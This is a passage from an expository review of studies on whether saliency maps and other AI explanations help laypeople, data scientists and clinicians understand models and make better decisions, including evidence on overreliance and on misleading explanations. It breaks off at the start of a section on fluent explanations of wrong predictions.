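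Saliency maps may also fail to reveal a fault that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues trained models on hand X-rays in which a hospital's tag appeared only on images from one age group. When an X-ray contained the tag, the maps usually marked it. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may check only X-rays without it, where the maps have no tag to mark. The maps also partly marked the tag for models that did not use it, so a marked tag did not prove that a model was faulty. When the misleading cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps were unreliable even though the researchers knew what to look for.

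*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanations can reveal unknown cues, but it relies on an automated test, which may detect differences between two sets of maps that an engineer would never notice.

Developers might do better than the general public. Interviews such as those by Krishna and colleagues show which explanation tools data scientists use, but not whether the tools help them find faults. Im and colleagues tested this with people who had machine-learning experience. One of their two models detected buses and trains. The other was meant to do the same, but was wrongly given cars, vans and trucks as its training examples. Participants judged which model was more likely to be right about a photograph.

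Participants chose correctly 67.8 percent of the time without maps. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps only while learning scored 80.0 percent, and those who also saw them during the test scored 48.9 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Even an artificial "oracle" map, designed to point strongly to the right answer, produced no significant improvement. The sample was small, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on each figure, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

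The oracle maps did help people describe the fault. Of the people who saw the maps, 41.7 percent mentioned that one model reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with 16.7 percent of those who did not. As with the cats and horses, people learned something about the model but did not make significantly better decisions about individual pictures.

### From one picture to the next

To predict a model's behaviour from a highlighted feature, a person has to know how much the feature matters, and a saliency map doesn't show this in a form that carries over to other images. Suppose a network detects a horse when its score is above 0.5. It gives one photograph a score of 0.8, and the map highlights the horse's legs. In the next photograph, a fence hides the legs. If this lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6, the network will still detect the horse, but if it lowers the score to 0.2, the network will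 miss it. The first photograph's map could look the same in both cases.

"Legs" is also the viewer's description, and the network may be responding to something else. Alqaraawi and colleagues show a photograph in which VGG16 wrongly detected a train, apparently because some edges near the bottom resembled rails. A person who has learned that the network responds to rails can predict this mistake only by guessing which other shapes will trigger the same response. Real rails may also affect the network differently when they are smaller, turned or partly hidden.

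Saliency maps can't mark properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or contrast, so Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that the maps may lead people to give these properties too little weight. A second task from Im and colleagues offers some support for this. Participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the output of a bus-and-train detector. Of those without maps, 83.3 percent noticed that the output did not change when the model had originally detected nothing. Only 12.5 percent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps mentioned this simple rule. One person with Grad-CAM maps decided instead that the model had trouble with vehicles seen from certain angles.

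Misses are especially hard to learn from. When VGG16 failed to detect a cat, the saliency map usually showed very little, so the viewer couldn't tell which features would have led the network to detect it. This may be one reason participants predicted so few of the misses.

Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend combining maps with a measure of how strongly a class depends on a feature across many images. For the horse, an engineer could cover the legs in several hundred photographs and count how often the network still detected the animal. The count would be a rough guide, because the covered photographs differ from those the network was trained on, but it would help people predict whether the network will detect a horse whose legs are hidden behind a fence.

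## Do explanations improve the decisions people make with AI?

Prediction tasks test whether people understand a model, but most users are trying to make good decisions. A loan officer wants to lend to people who will repay, and a radiologist wants the right diagnosis. To test whether explanations improve such decisions, researchers give people cases with known answers, vary the help they get and count how often they decide correctly.

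### Choosing the right comparison

Suppose a bank asks its loan officers to judge old applications whose outcomes it already knows. Officers working alone are right 60 percent of the time, those who see the model's advice 72 percent, and those who see the advice with an explanation 73 percent. The advice added 12 percentage points and the explanation added 1, but the company that sells the system could truthfully advertise that its explainable AI raised accuracy by 13 points. To measure the explanation's effect, the bank has to compare the two groups that saw the advice, because they differ only in the explanation.

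The model's accuracy on its own also matters. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, the bank would make fewer mistakes by always following its advice than by letting the officers decide when to follow it.

Even a real gain from explanations can have different causes. For a yes-or-no decision,

```
accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × O
```

where *p* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *F* is how often people follow it when it is right, and *O* is how often they overrule it when it is wrong. Ideally, an explanation would raise both *F* and *O*. But suppose it just makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, good or bad. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, they gain 7.5 points on the good advice and lose 2.5 on the bad. Their accuracy rises by 5 points, although they have become worse at catching mistakes. If the model is right only 40 percent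 of the time, the same change costs them 2 points. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance.

### Guessing ages and checking labels

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess strangers' ages from photographs of their faces. Some worked alone, and others also saw a neural network's guess, with or without a saliency map made with integrated gradients. The researchers also tried two kinds of faulty map. One came from a second network, trained on photographs whose background brightness gave away the person's age. The other showed random blobs near the edge of the picture. Both appeared next to the first network's guess, so only the map differed.

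| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10.0 |
| The network's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and its genuine map | 8.0 |
| The guess and a map from the faulty network | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 |
| The guess, from a fallible teammate called "Pat" | 8.0 |
| The guess as a range of ages | 8.0 |

Seeing the network's guess cut the average error by 1.6 years. None of the maps made a statistically significant difference beyond that. Giving the network a name and a picture of a robot worked as well as showing its genuine map. The experiment had a 93 percent chance of detecting a one-year difference between groups, but it could have missed a benefit of a few months.

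The faulty maps didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the network's guesses, even when those guesses were poor. People rated the genuine maps 5.37 out of 7 for how clear and reasonable they seemed, and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the network had done badly at finding the face, but went along with it because "the ages sound mostly correct".

Maps shown without the network's guess barely helped either. General advice to look mainly around the eyes and at lines on the face seemed more useful, reducing the error by about 1.2 years without any guess from the network.

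In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it, and some also saw a map. For everyday objects, people were right 84.8 percent of the time with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8 percent with a map. Software that accepted every label above a set confidence level was right 80.8 percent of the time.

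This is one of the better results for saliency maps. But it may have little to do with explaining the network, because one of the maps that helped came from a separate program that marks whatever stands out in a picture. Perhaps people just looked more carefully at the main object.

The benefit also disappeared when participants knew less about the subject. On dog breeds, the software alone was right 81.1 percent of the time, and people did worse than that with or without heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues also used a harder set in which two thirds of the labels were wrong, partly because they altered some photographs to fool the network. On everyday objects in this set, people with Grad-CAM maps scored 72.6 percent and people with only the confidence score scored 72.4 percent. On dogs, another mapping method lowered accuracy from 61.7 to 56.7 percent. The heatmaps usually marked a large part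 of the dog's body, which is little help to someone who doesn't know how the breeds differ.

### Showing people the whole model

A saliency map reveals only part of how a complex model works. An alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested with apartment prices in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). According to Chu and colleagues, people did not price apartments better with a simple, transparent model, and the transparency made them worse at detecting its errors.

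Chu and colleagues connect the result with research on information overload, while Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, attribute it to people focusing on the model's reasoning instead of the case. Someone checking that a formula has added up an apartment's features correctly may not notice that the apartment is unusual in a way the formula ignores. A readable model still helps an auditor, who has time to examine the formula, but it may not help someone using it to make one decision after another.

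In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied how accurate people and AI are together on tasks such as deciding whether a written review is positive. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, explanations improved performance by making people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. In the formula above, *F* rose and *O* fell. This helps when the AI is accurate, but it defeats the purpose of having a person check the answers.

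### Sixty-eight studies of saliency maps

The psychologist Romy Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies from 52 publications on how saliency maps affect what people can do. Of these, 47 compared maps with no explanation:

- 26 studies (55.3 percent) found some benefit.
- 33 studies (70.2 percent) found no effect in at least one comparison.
- 14 studies (29.8 percent) found some cost, such as lower accuracy or slower work.

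The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can count in several groups. A study that found maps helped with one kind of image and hindered with another counts in both groups. The percentages show how often each result occurred, not how large it was, so we can't tell from them whether a typical map does more good than harm.

The results depended heavily on the task. Some tasks are about the AI, such as predicting its output or checking whether it relies on an irrelevant cue. Maps helped most consistently with finding this kind of fault. But in one study Romy Müller includes, the study of dog-breed models described earlier, some people still recommended a faulty model for sale. Maps did not help people understand why a network confused two similar classes.

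Other tasks are about the image, such as naming the species of a bird. For these tasks, Romy Müller found no convincing evidence that saliency maps improve ordinary classification, whether easy or difficult. Two studies reported benefits, but they compared people who had maps with random guessing or with randomly chosen parts of the image. People can easily beat those baselines without learning anything useful from a map.

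The effect of saliency maps also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, maps tended to help when its output was wrong, probably because a map that highlights the snow behind a husky can reveal the fault. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the output was right, since a map that marks a bird's distinctive feature is useful only if the network has found the correct one.

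Maps did consistently help people learn to classify images for themselves. In these studies, people who saw maps during training scored higher on a later test than people who didn't. They learned from the maps where to look, much as people in the age experiment learned from the general advice about eyes and facial lines. In a chess study, one kind of map also helped experienced players choose moves by showing them where to look, but two other kinds made their choices worse.

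Only 52.9 percent of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, and Romy Müller set no minimum sample size. Some of the reported benefits and harms may therefore be due to chance, and some of the null results may come from studies too small to detect an effect.

The review also had to leave out studies in which people searched images for a target, because their design didn't separate the benefit of the AI from the benefit of the map. This gap is significant because finding a target depends on knowing where to look, and older research on visual inspection shows that correct highlighting helps.

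### How large is the average effect?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The experiments covered several kinds of explanation, not only saliency maps, and used tasks in which people chose an answer that was either right or wrong. The meta-analysis excluded prediction tasks.

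The results are standardised differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average scores by how much individual scores typically vary. People with advice and an explanation outperformed people with no support by 0.52 (4,589 participants), but outperformed people with advice alone by only 0.09 (7,706 participants). If individual scores typically varied by 12 percentage points, these differences would be about six points and one point. Most of the improvement clearly comes from the advice, although subtracting one estimate from the other wouldn't give its exact effect because they come from partly different experiments.

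The estimate of 0.09 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16, which just excludes zero. An earlier analysis of 16 experiments, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), gave the same estimate, but its interval included zero.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment, excluding participants after the experiment started, and choosing which results to report.

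| Risk of bias | Advice and explanation compared with no support | Advice and explanation compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| High | No experiments | 0.28 |
| All experiments | 0.52 | 0.09 |

In the comparison between AI advice with an explanation and AI advice alone, the experiments with the highest risk of bias showed the largest gains, and the gain in the low-risk experiments was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. The comparison with no help showed no such pattern, so there is much stronger evidence that people do better with AI advice and an explanation than with no help.

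Some explanations could help and others hurt even if the average effect is near zero. Haag found moderate variation between the experiments, most of it due to five unusual results. The type of explanation did not account for the variation.

### Two results from 2026

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of advice and explanation by revealing them one at a time. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a heatmap or a written explanation.

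Participants were right 37.0 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after seeing its explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation, so they became more confident after the explanation but no more accurate.

A larger experiment from the same year appears to contradict this, but the effect was small and the evidence borderline. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, from roughly 62 to 65 percent. That corresponds to an increase of about 16 percent in the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), with a 95 percent interval from no change to a 33 percent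 increase.

The gain came from people following the AI more often. They followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations therefore did not make them detectably better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than any of the groups.

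The two results are compatible. A study of 27 people could easily miss a gain of three points, and the students had already seen the AI's answer and chosen their own before any explanation appeared. Both results are also consistent with the small average effect in Haag.

Cohen and colleagues found a much larger gain in another experiment. Eighty students answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with help from an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5 percent, and those who also saw its written explanation scored 72.5 percent. The group with explanations followed correct answers more often (89.2 percent compared with 62.5 percent) and also found the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5 percent compared with 27.5 percent). So *F* and *O* both rose, and students with explanations did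 better than the AI alone.

The exact size of this gain is uncertain because the study had only 20 people per group and ten questions, but the gain is hard to dismiss because people did not simply agree with the AI more often. Any general theory of how explanations affect decisions has to account for both this gain and the many results near zero.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposes that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking the AI's answer easy enough to be worth the effort.

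Suppose a person earns 10p for each correct answer and thinks the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. If checking would always reveal the right answer, it is worth 2.5p to her on average. If she would give up 4p to avoid the effort of checking, she will accept the AI's answer unchecked. An explanation that reduces that figure to 1p makes checking worthwhile, and she will then catch some mistakes. A long or confusing explanation leaves the figure at 4p or more, so she ignores the explanation.

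Vasconcelos tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and the money on offer, all affected overreliance. The last study measured how much people valued different explanations, and its results further supported the account. Mazes suit the account well because checking a drawn route is much easier than finding one.

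The account also fits many of the other results. An LSAT explanation sets out an argument that a reader can compare with the text. A map that highlights wrinkles does not make it easier to check whether a person is 43 or 51, and a map of a dog's body does not help someone who can't tell the breeds apart. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations in the car experiment described how the system had reached its advice but gave people no new evidence about the car. If the transparent apartment model overloaded people with information, it made its predictions harder to check.

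Other results fit less well. The LSAT explanations written by human experts also set out arguments that people could check, but students who saw them scored only 55.5 percent. Perhaps the AI's explanations were easier to follow, as students' ratings of clarity suggest, but nobody measured the effort either kind required. Without that measurement, a reader could too easily conclude afterwards that any explanation that helped must have taken little effort to check.

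Paying people to be accurate is not enough either. Cohen and colleagues paid the students for every correct puzzle, and Chu and colleagues paid bonuses for the best age guesses, but heatmaps did not significantly improve accuracy in either study. This makes sense if the heatmaps gave people no practical way to check the answer, because a larger reward would not give them one. The account is therefore most useful for prompting designers to ask what a user could check with a given explanation and how long that would take.

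### Learning when the AI is wrong

People may also need practice to use explanations well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session and never found out which answers were correct. They had little chance to learn when the AI made mistakes or what its explanations looked like when it did.

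Berger and colleagues compared how well people did when working with AI against a baseline of the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. People given explanations but no feedback on the correct answers did worse than this baseline by a standardised difference of 0.31. Those given both did better than it by 0.30, although the range of plausible values included zero.

Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none of them varied whether participants received it. The difference may therefore come from something else about those studies, such as easier tasks. If feedback is the cause, the usual short experiment underestimates how much explanations could help someone who works with the same system every day.

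Not every workplace could provide that feedback. A bank finds out months or years later whether its borrowers repaid their loans. It usually doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its loan officers would rarely learn that a refusal had been a mistake.

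## Do explanations help doctors and other professionals?

Most of the people in those experiments were students or members of the public. An explanation might help a radiologist more, because she can compare a heatmap with what she has learned about pneumonia over years of practice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people, nearly all of them health professionals, evaluated explanations from medical-imaging models. Thirty-seven (72.5 percent) used feature attributions, usually drawn as heatmaps.

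The table shows how often the studies reported a positive result. It counts only those that measured the outcome directly.

| Effect of the explanation | Studies that measured it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found it useful for their work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Clinicians understood it | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Clinicians trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Clinicians made better diagnoses or decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
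| Clinicians were less likely to accept wrong output | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The figure for diagnoses is less encouraging than it looks, because a study could count as positive even if most of the gain came from the AI's advice. In one of the better studies, Jin and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent when they worked alone to 87.7 percent once they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 percent once they also saw a SmoothGrad map.

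The last step, a gain of 0.8 percentage points, was not statistically significant. If every neurosurgeon judged all 25 scans, it amounts to a net gain of seven correct decisions out of 875. The maps also made some decisions worse, since 31 percent of those that people changed because of them were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless list the whole rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent among the positive results. The company in the earlier example made the same mistake when it credited its explanations with the effect of its advice.

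*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a wider review, found more mixed results. Of 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with unexplained AI.

Many of the imaging studies were also weak. Thirty-three of the 51 had ten participants or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent at high risk of bias. The largest had 118 participants, who were not medical experts. Several of the more careful studies with clinicians found that explanations didn't help or made things worse. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model. The clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate with maps of the tumour's position than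 with the simplest version of the AI's advice.

Clinicians may not notice that they have misunderstood an explanation. In another study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an AI's outputs better than they did. Hospital staff surveyed about heatmaps could therefore rate them as clear and useful even if the tool does not help patients.

### When the model is wrong

Heatmaps could still be useful if they helped doctors recognize when to ignore the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease.

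Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model and some with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps as well. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

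Clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. Heatmaps seemed to reduce the loss from the biased models by about two points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

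A mammography study found a similar result. According to Ud Din and colleagues, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) compared different forms of explanation using 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' overreliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how radiologists use this kind of information, not whether a particular attribution method is accurate.

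A possible reason comes from an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), in which physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A doctor who hasn't noticed a problem has little reason to study the saliency map more closely, so the map can't easily serve as a warning.

Heatmaps can also lead doctors to see disease in healthy patients. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic damage. Without the model's help, the doctors detected 79.4 percent of moderate or worse cases. This rose to 87.5 percent when they saw the model's grade and 88.7 percent when they also saw a heatmap made with integrated gradients.

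That is a benefit from AI, though the heatmap contributed little of it. For patients without the disease, the ophthalmologists were less accurate with the grade and heatmap than they were alone. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) also note this drawback in *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. One plausible cause is that a coloured patch on a healthy retina looks like a sign of disease. Such overdiagnosis can lead to unnecessary appointments and tests.

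The screening system in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* shows heatmaps only when the model detects disease, partly because heatmaps can slow graders down. Images that the model correctly classifies as healthy therefore have no heatmap. But false alarms still come with one, even though that is when a doctor most needs to doubt the model.

### Maps that experts disagree with

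Experts can at least tell whether a heatmap marks the place where they see a problem. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) tested this with 12 reporting radiographers, who in the United Kingdom have extra training to write diagnoses from X-rays. Each judged 18 examinations of shoulders, arms or hands. They saw Grad-CAM heatmaps first and then the network's verdict of normal or abnormal.

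On 144 occasions, a radiographer found an abnormality and could compare its position with the heatmap. The two matched completely 22.2 percent of the time, partly 31.9 percent of the time and not at all 45.8 percent of the time. Yet the radiographers' most common diagnosis was the same as the network's in 26 of the 30 examinations, and individual radiographers rejected the network's diagnosis outright in only 23 of 216 judgements.

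The network therefore often agreed with the radiographers about the diagnosis while its map highlighted a different part of the image. As with the chest X-rays discussed earlier, the maps may have been inaccurate, or the network may have relied on something the radiographers would not have used. The radiographers trusted the network less when the heatmap matched their own view less. That may be sensible if the network uses a shortcut, but it is a mistake if the network is sound and only the map is wrong. The radiographers said they would definitely change their diagnosis in only two of the 216 judgements.

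In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 40 radiographers and 54 students with a network that was right about only 12 of 21 examinations. When an image contained a fracture, participants' accuracy fell from 65.9 percent to 57.6 percent after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4 percent once they saw the network's diagnosis and confidence. The less experienced students were easier to sway, changing their minds after seeing a heatmap 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for radiographers.

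Participants always saw the heatmap before the network's diagnosis, so they had to interpret it without knowing what it was meant to explain. A hospital would probably show both together, which might do less harm. The conditions were also far from clinical, since 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone and each person judged only three examinations.

### Two maps that looked the same to geneticists

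Specialists learn to recognise some genetic conditions from the shape of the eyes, nose or mouth. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to identify five such conditions in photographs. Each geneticist judged 18 faces alone and then again with help from a network. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the network was wrong about a third of them.

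Eighteen geneticists saw only the network's probabilities. The other 13 also saw a saliency map and a chart, meant to be easier to read, that added up the map's scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points in the first group and 3.1 in the second, a difference well within the variation between people. When the network was wrong, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups.

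The geneticists became slightly less confident when an explanation accompanied a wrong prediction, but their answers did not improve. In one case, the network mistook Kabuki syndrome for another condition, to which it gave a probability of 89.5 percent. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can be a sign of Kabuki syndrome, yet geneticists who saw the map were more likely to be misled than those who didn't.

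On a scale from −2 to +2, the geneticists rated the saliency map's usefulness at −0.44 and the chart's at −0.55. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.927, and participants used the two names interchangeably in their written comments. Sümer and colleagues conclude that the geneticists did not distinguish between the map and the chart. That seems likely, though they could also have told the two apart and found both unhelpful. The chart summarized the same pixel scores as the map, so it gave them no new evidence about the patient.

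### Explanations based on dermatologists' reasoning

The best evidence in favour of explanations for doctors comes from a system that did more than highlight parts of an image. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested it with 76 dermatologists. Each dermatologist first used the AI's prediction to help diagnose 16 magnified images of skin, half showing melanoma and half showing harmless moles. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with both the prediction and an explanation.

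The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.013) but small, equivalent to a little under half an extra correct image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Experience had no detectable effect on who benefited.

The explanation named a characteristic that dermatologists already use to recognise melanomas or moles, and outlined where the AI had detected it. An ordinary heatmap shows only the location. Naming the characteristic as well lets a dermatologist look at the skin and decide whether it is really there. On Vasconcelos's account of overreliance, such an easy check should be useful.

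The researchers trained the network to produce these explanations using images in which dermatologists had marked the relevant signs. They showed only the explanation in which the network was most confident. In an earlier experiment by the same group, dermatologists saw all of the explanations, including doubtful ones, and had more tasks to do. Their accuracy was also higher with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing fewer explanations may have helped in the later experiment, although the system was also more accurate.

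An explanation can use terms dermatologists know and still not reflect how the network reached its diagnosis. The network has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, and the researchers trained the diagnosis on many images that had no marked signs. The network could therefore identify a real sign of melanoma without having used that sign in its diagnosis. The sign might still help a dermatologist, because it is evidence about the patient either way. But someone investigating why the system had missed a cancer could not assume that the named sign caused the error.

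Some of the improvement could have come from practice or from a more careful second look, because all the dermatologists saw the version without explanations first and then saw the same images in the same order. The researchers did not tell them that the images were the same, and they cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but this does not rule out either effect. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part under controlled conditions with a dedicated eye tracker, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 percent, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

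The experiment also had no group with plain heatmaps, so it doesn't show that named signs work better than heatmaps. Doctors seem to prefer explanations that resemble their own reasoning. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports that the explanation closest to clinical reasoning earned the most trust in interviews about a system for judging how far a cancer has spread. Another type of explanation helped radiologists find the system's errors on individual spots in the scan, but not errors in how it combined the spots into a stage.

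### Small studies with very large gains

A few studies report much bigger effects. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM heatmaps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and cut their reading time by about a quarter. If heatmaps had this effect generally, they would remove nearly all of radiologists' errors.

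Only three radiologists took part. They read every image first without a heatmap and then with one, so they would probably have been faster the second time anyway. Nady and colleagues don't mention a break between the two readings or a comparison in which the radiologists saw the model's prediction without a heatmap. The improvement could have come from practice, the prediction or the heatmap.

The number of images is misleading too. The radiologists read 912, but the study's test set of that size came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. Images of the same person's lungs are not independent cases. A gain of 3.2 percentage points is about 29 images per radiologist, fewer than the images from one patient. If the radiologists read that test set, the whole improvement could in principle reflect a change of mind about one patient. The model was also about 99.5 percent accurate on its test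 set, so a radiologist could have got nearly the same score by copying its answers.

Other favourable results are limited to correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot that included only correct advice, so it could measure how often people follow good advice but not how often they overrule bad advice. The benefit in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also depends on the advice being correct. These results could matter in a clinic that has no specialist and a very accurate model, but they don't show what will happen when the model makes a mistake.

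### Data scientists who misread the tools

Doctors might have trouble with explanations because they lack training in machine learning. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied people with that training, watching 11 data scientists use explanation tools and surveying another 197. The tools were SHAP and a generalised additive model, an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

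The researchers had put common faults into the data, such as missing ages replaced with the average age. This can appear in the charts as an odd spike at that age. Some participants accepted the charts without question, and others noticed something strange but thought of a reason it might be true. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools more than they should have.

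The generalised additive model is faithful by design, so better attribution methods would not have prevented these mistakes. Such mistakes could also affect people outside the data science team. If a lender's analyst misreads a SHAP chart, a refused applicant may receive a notice that gives the wrong reason, even if the scores in the chart are correct.

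## Can explanations make people accept wrong or unfair decisions?

Explanations can make people follow a model's advice more often without helping them notice its mistakes, as in the earlier used-car experiment. They may also lead a refused applicant to stop objecting before she knows whether the refusal was a mistake. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, so the most useful experiments include a biased model, a wrong prediction or an explanation with no real content.

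### Randomly highlighted words

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. People working alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, close to chance, while a simple model was right 87 percent of the time.

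Some people saw only the model's prediction for each review. Others also saw ten highlighted words, with darker shading for the words that most influenced the prediction. For another group, the researchers highlighted ten random words. The researchers measured trust as the share of reviews on which a person's answer matched the model's prediction.

People who saw random highlights, which had nothing to do with how the model worked, followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. They followed it 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for people who saw genuine highlights. The genuine highlights therefore had some effect of their own, but part of the extra trust came from seeing any highlights at all. Lai and Tan compare this to a placebo effect.

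The extra trust helped in this experiment because the model was usually right. People's accuracy rose from 61.9 percent when they saw only the verdict to 72.5 percent when they also saw genuine highlights. But people who saw genuine highlights did not follow correct verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones.

### Approving a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could lead people to approve a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted to include past jail terms and past failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not jail terms or failures to appear.

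Forty-one students took part in this stage. The model was a short set of rules, so the researchers could show it directly to some of them, while others saw one of three explanations of it. Each student then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two relevant facts | 10% |
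| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with the two relevant facts but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between one student in ten and seven or more in ten. Although the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, most students still trusted the model when race and gender were missing from the explanation.

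All three explanations reproduced the model's outputs for more than 97 percent of defendants. An auditor who checked only this agreement would have accepted the misleading explanations. Rudin's example of rearrest predictions illustrates the same problem.

### Fluent explanations of wrong predictions

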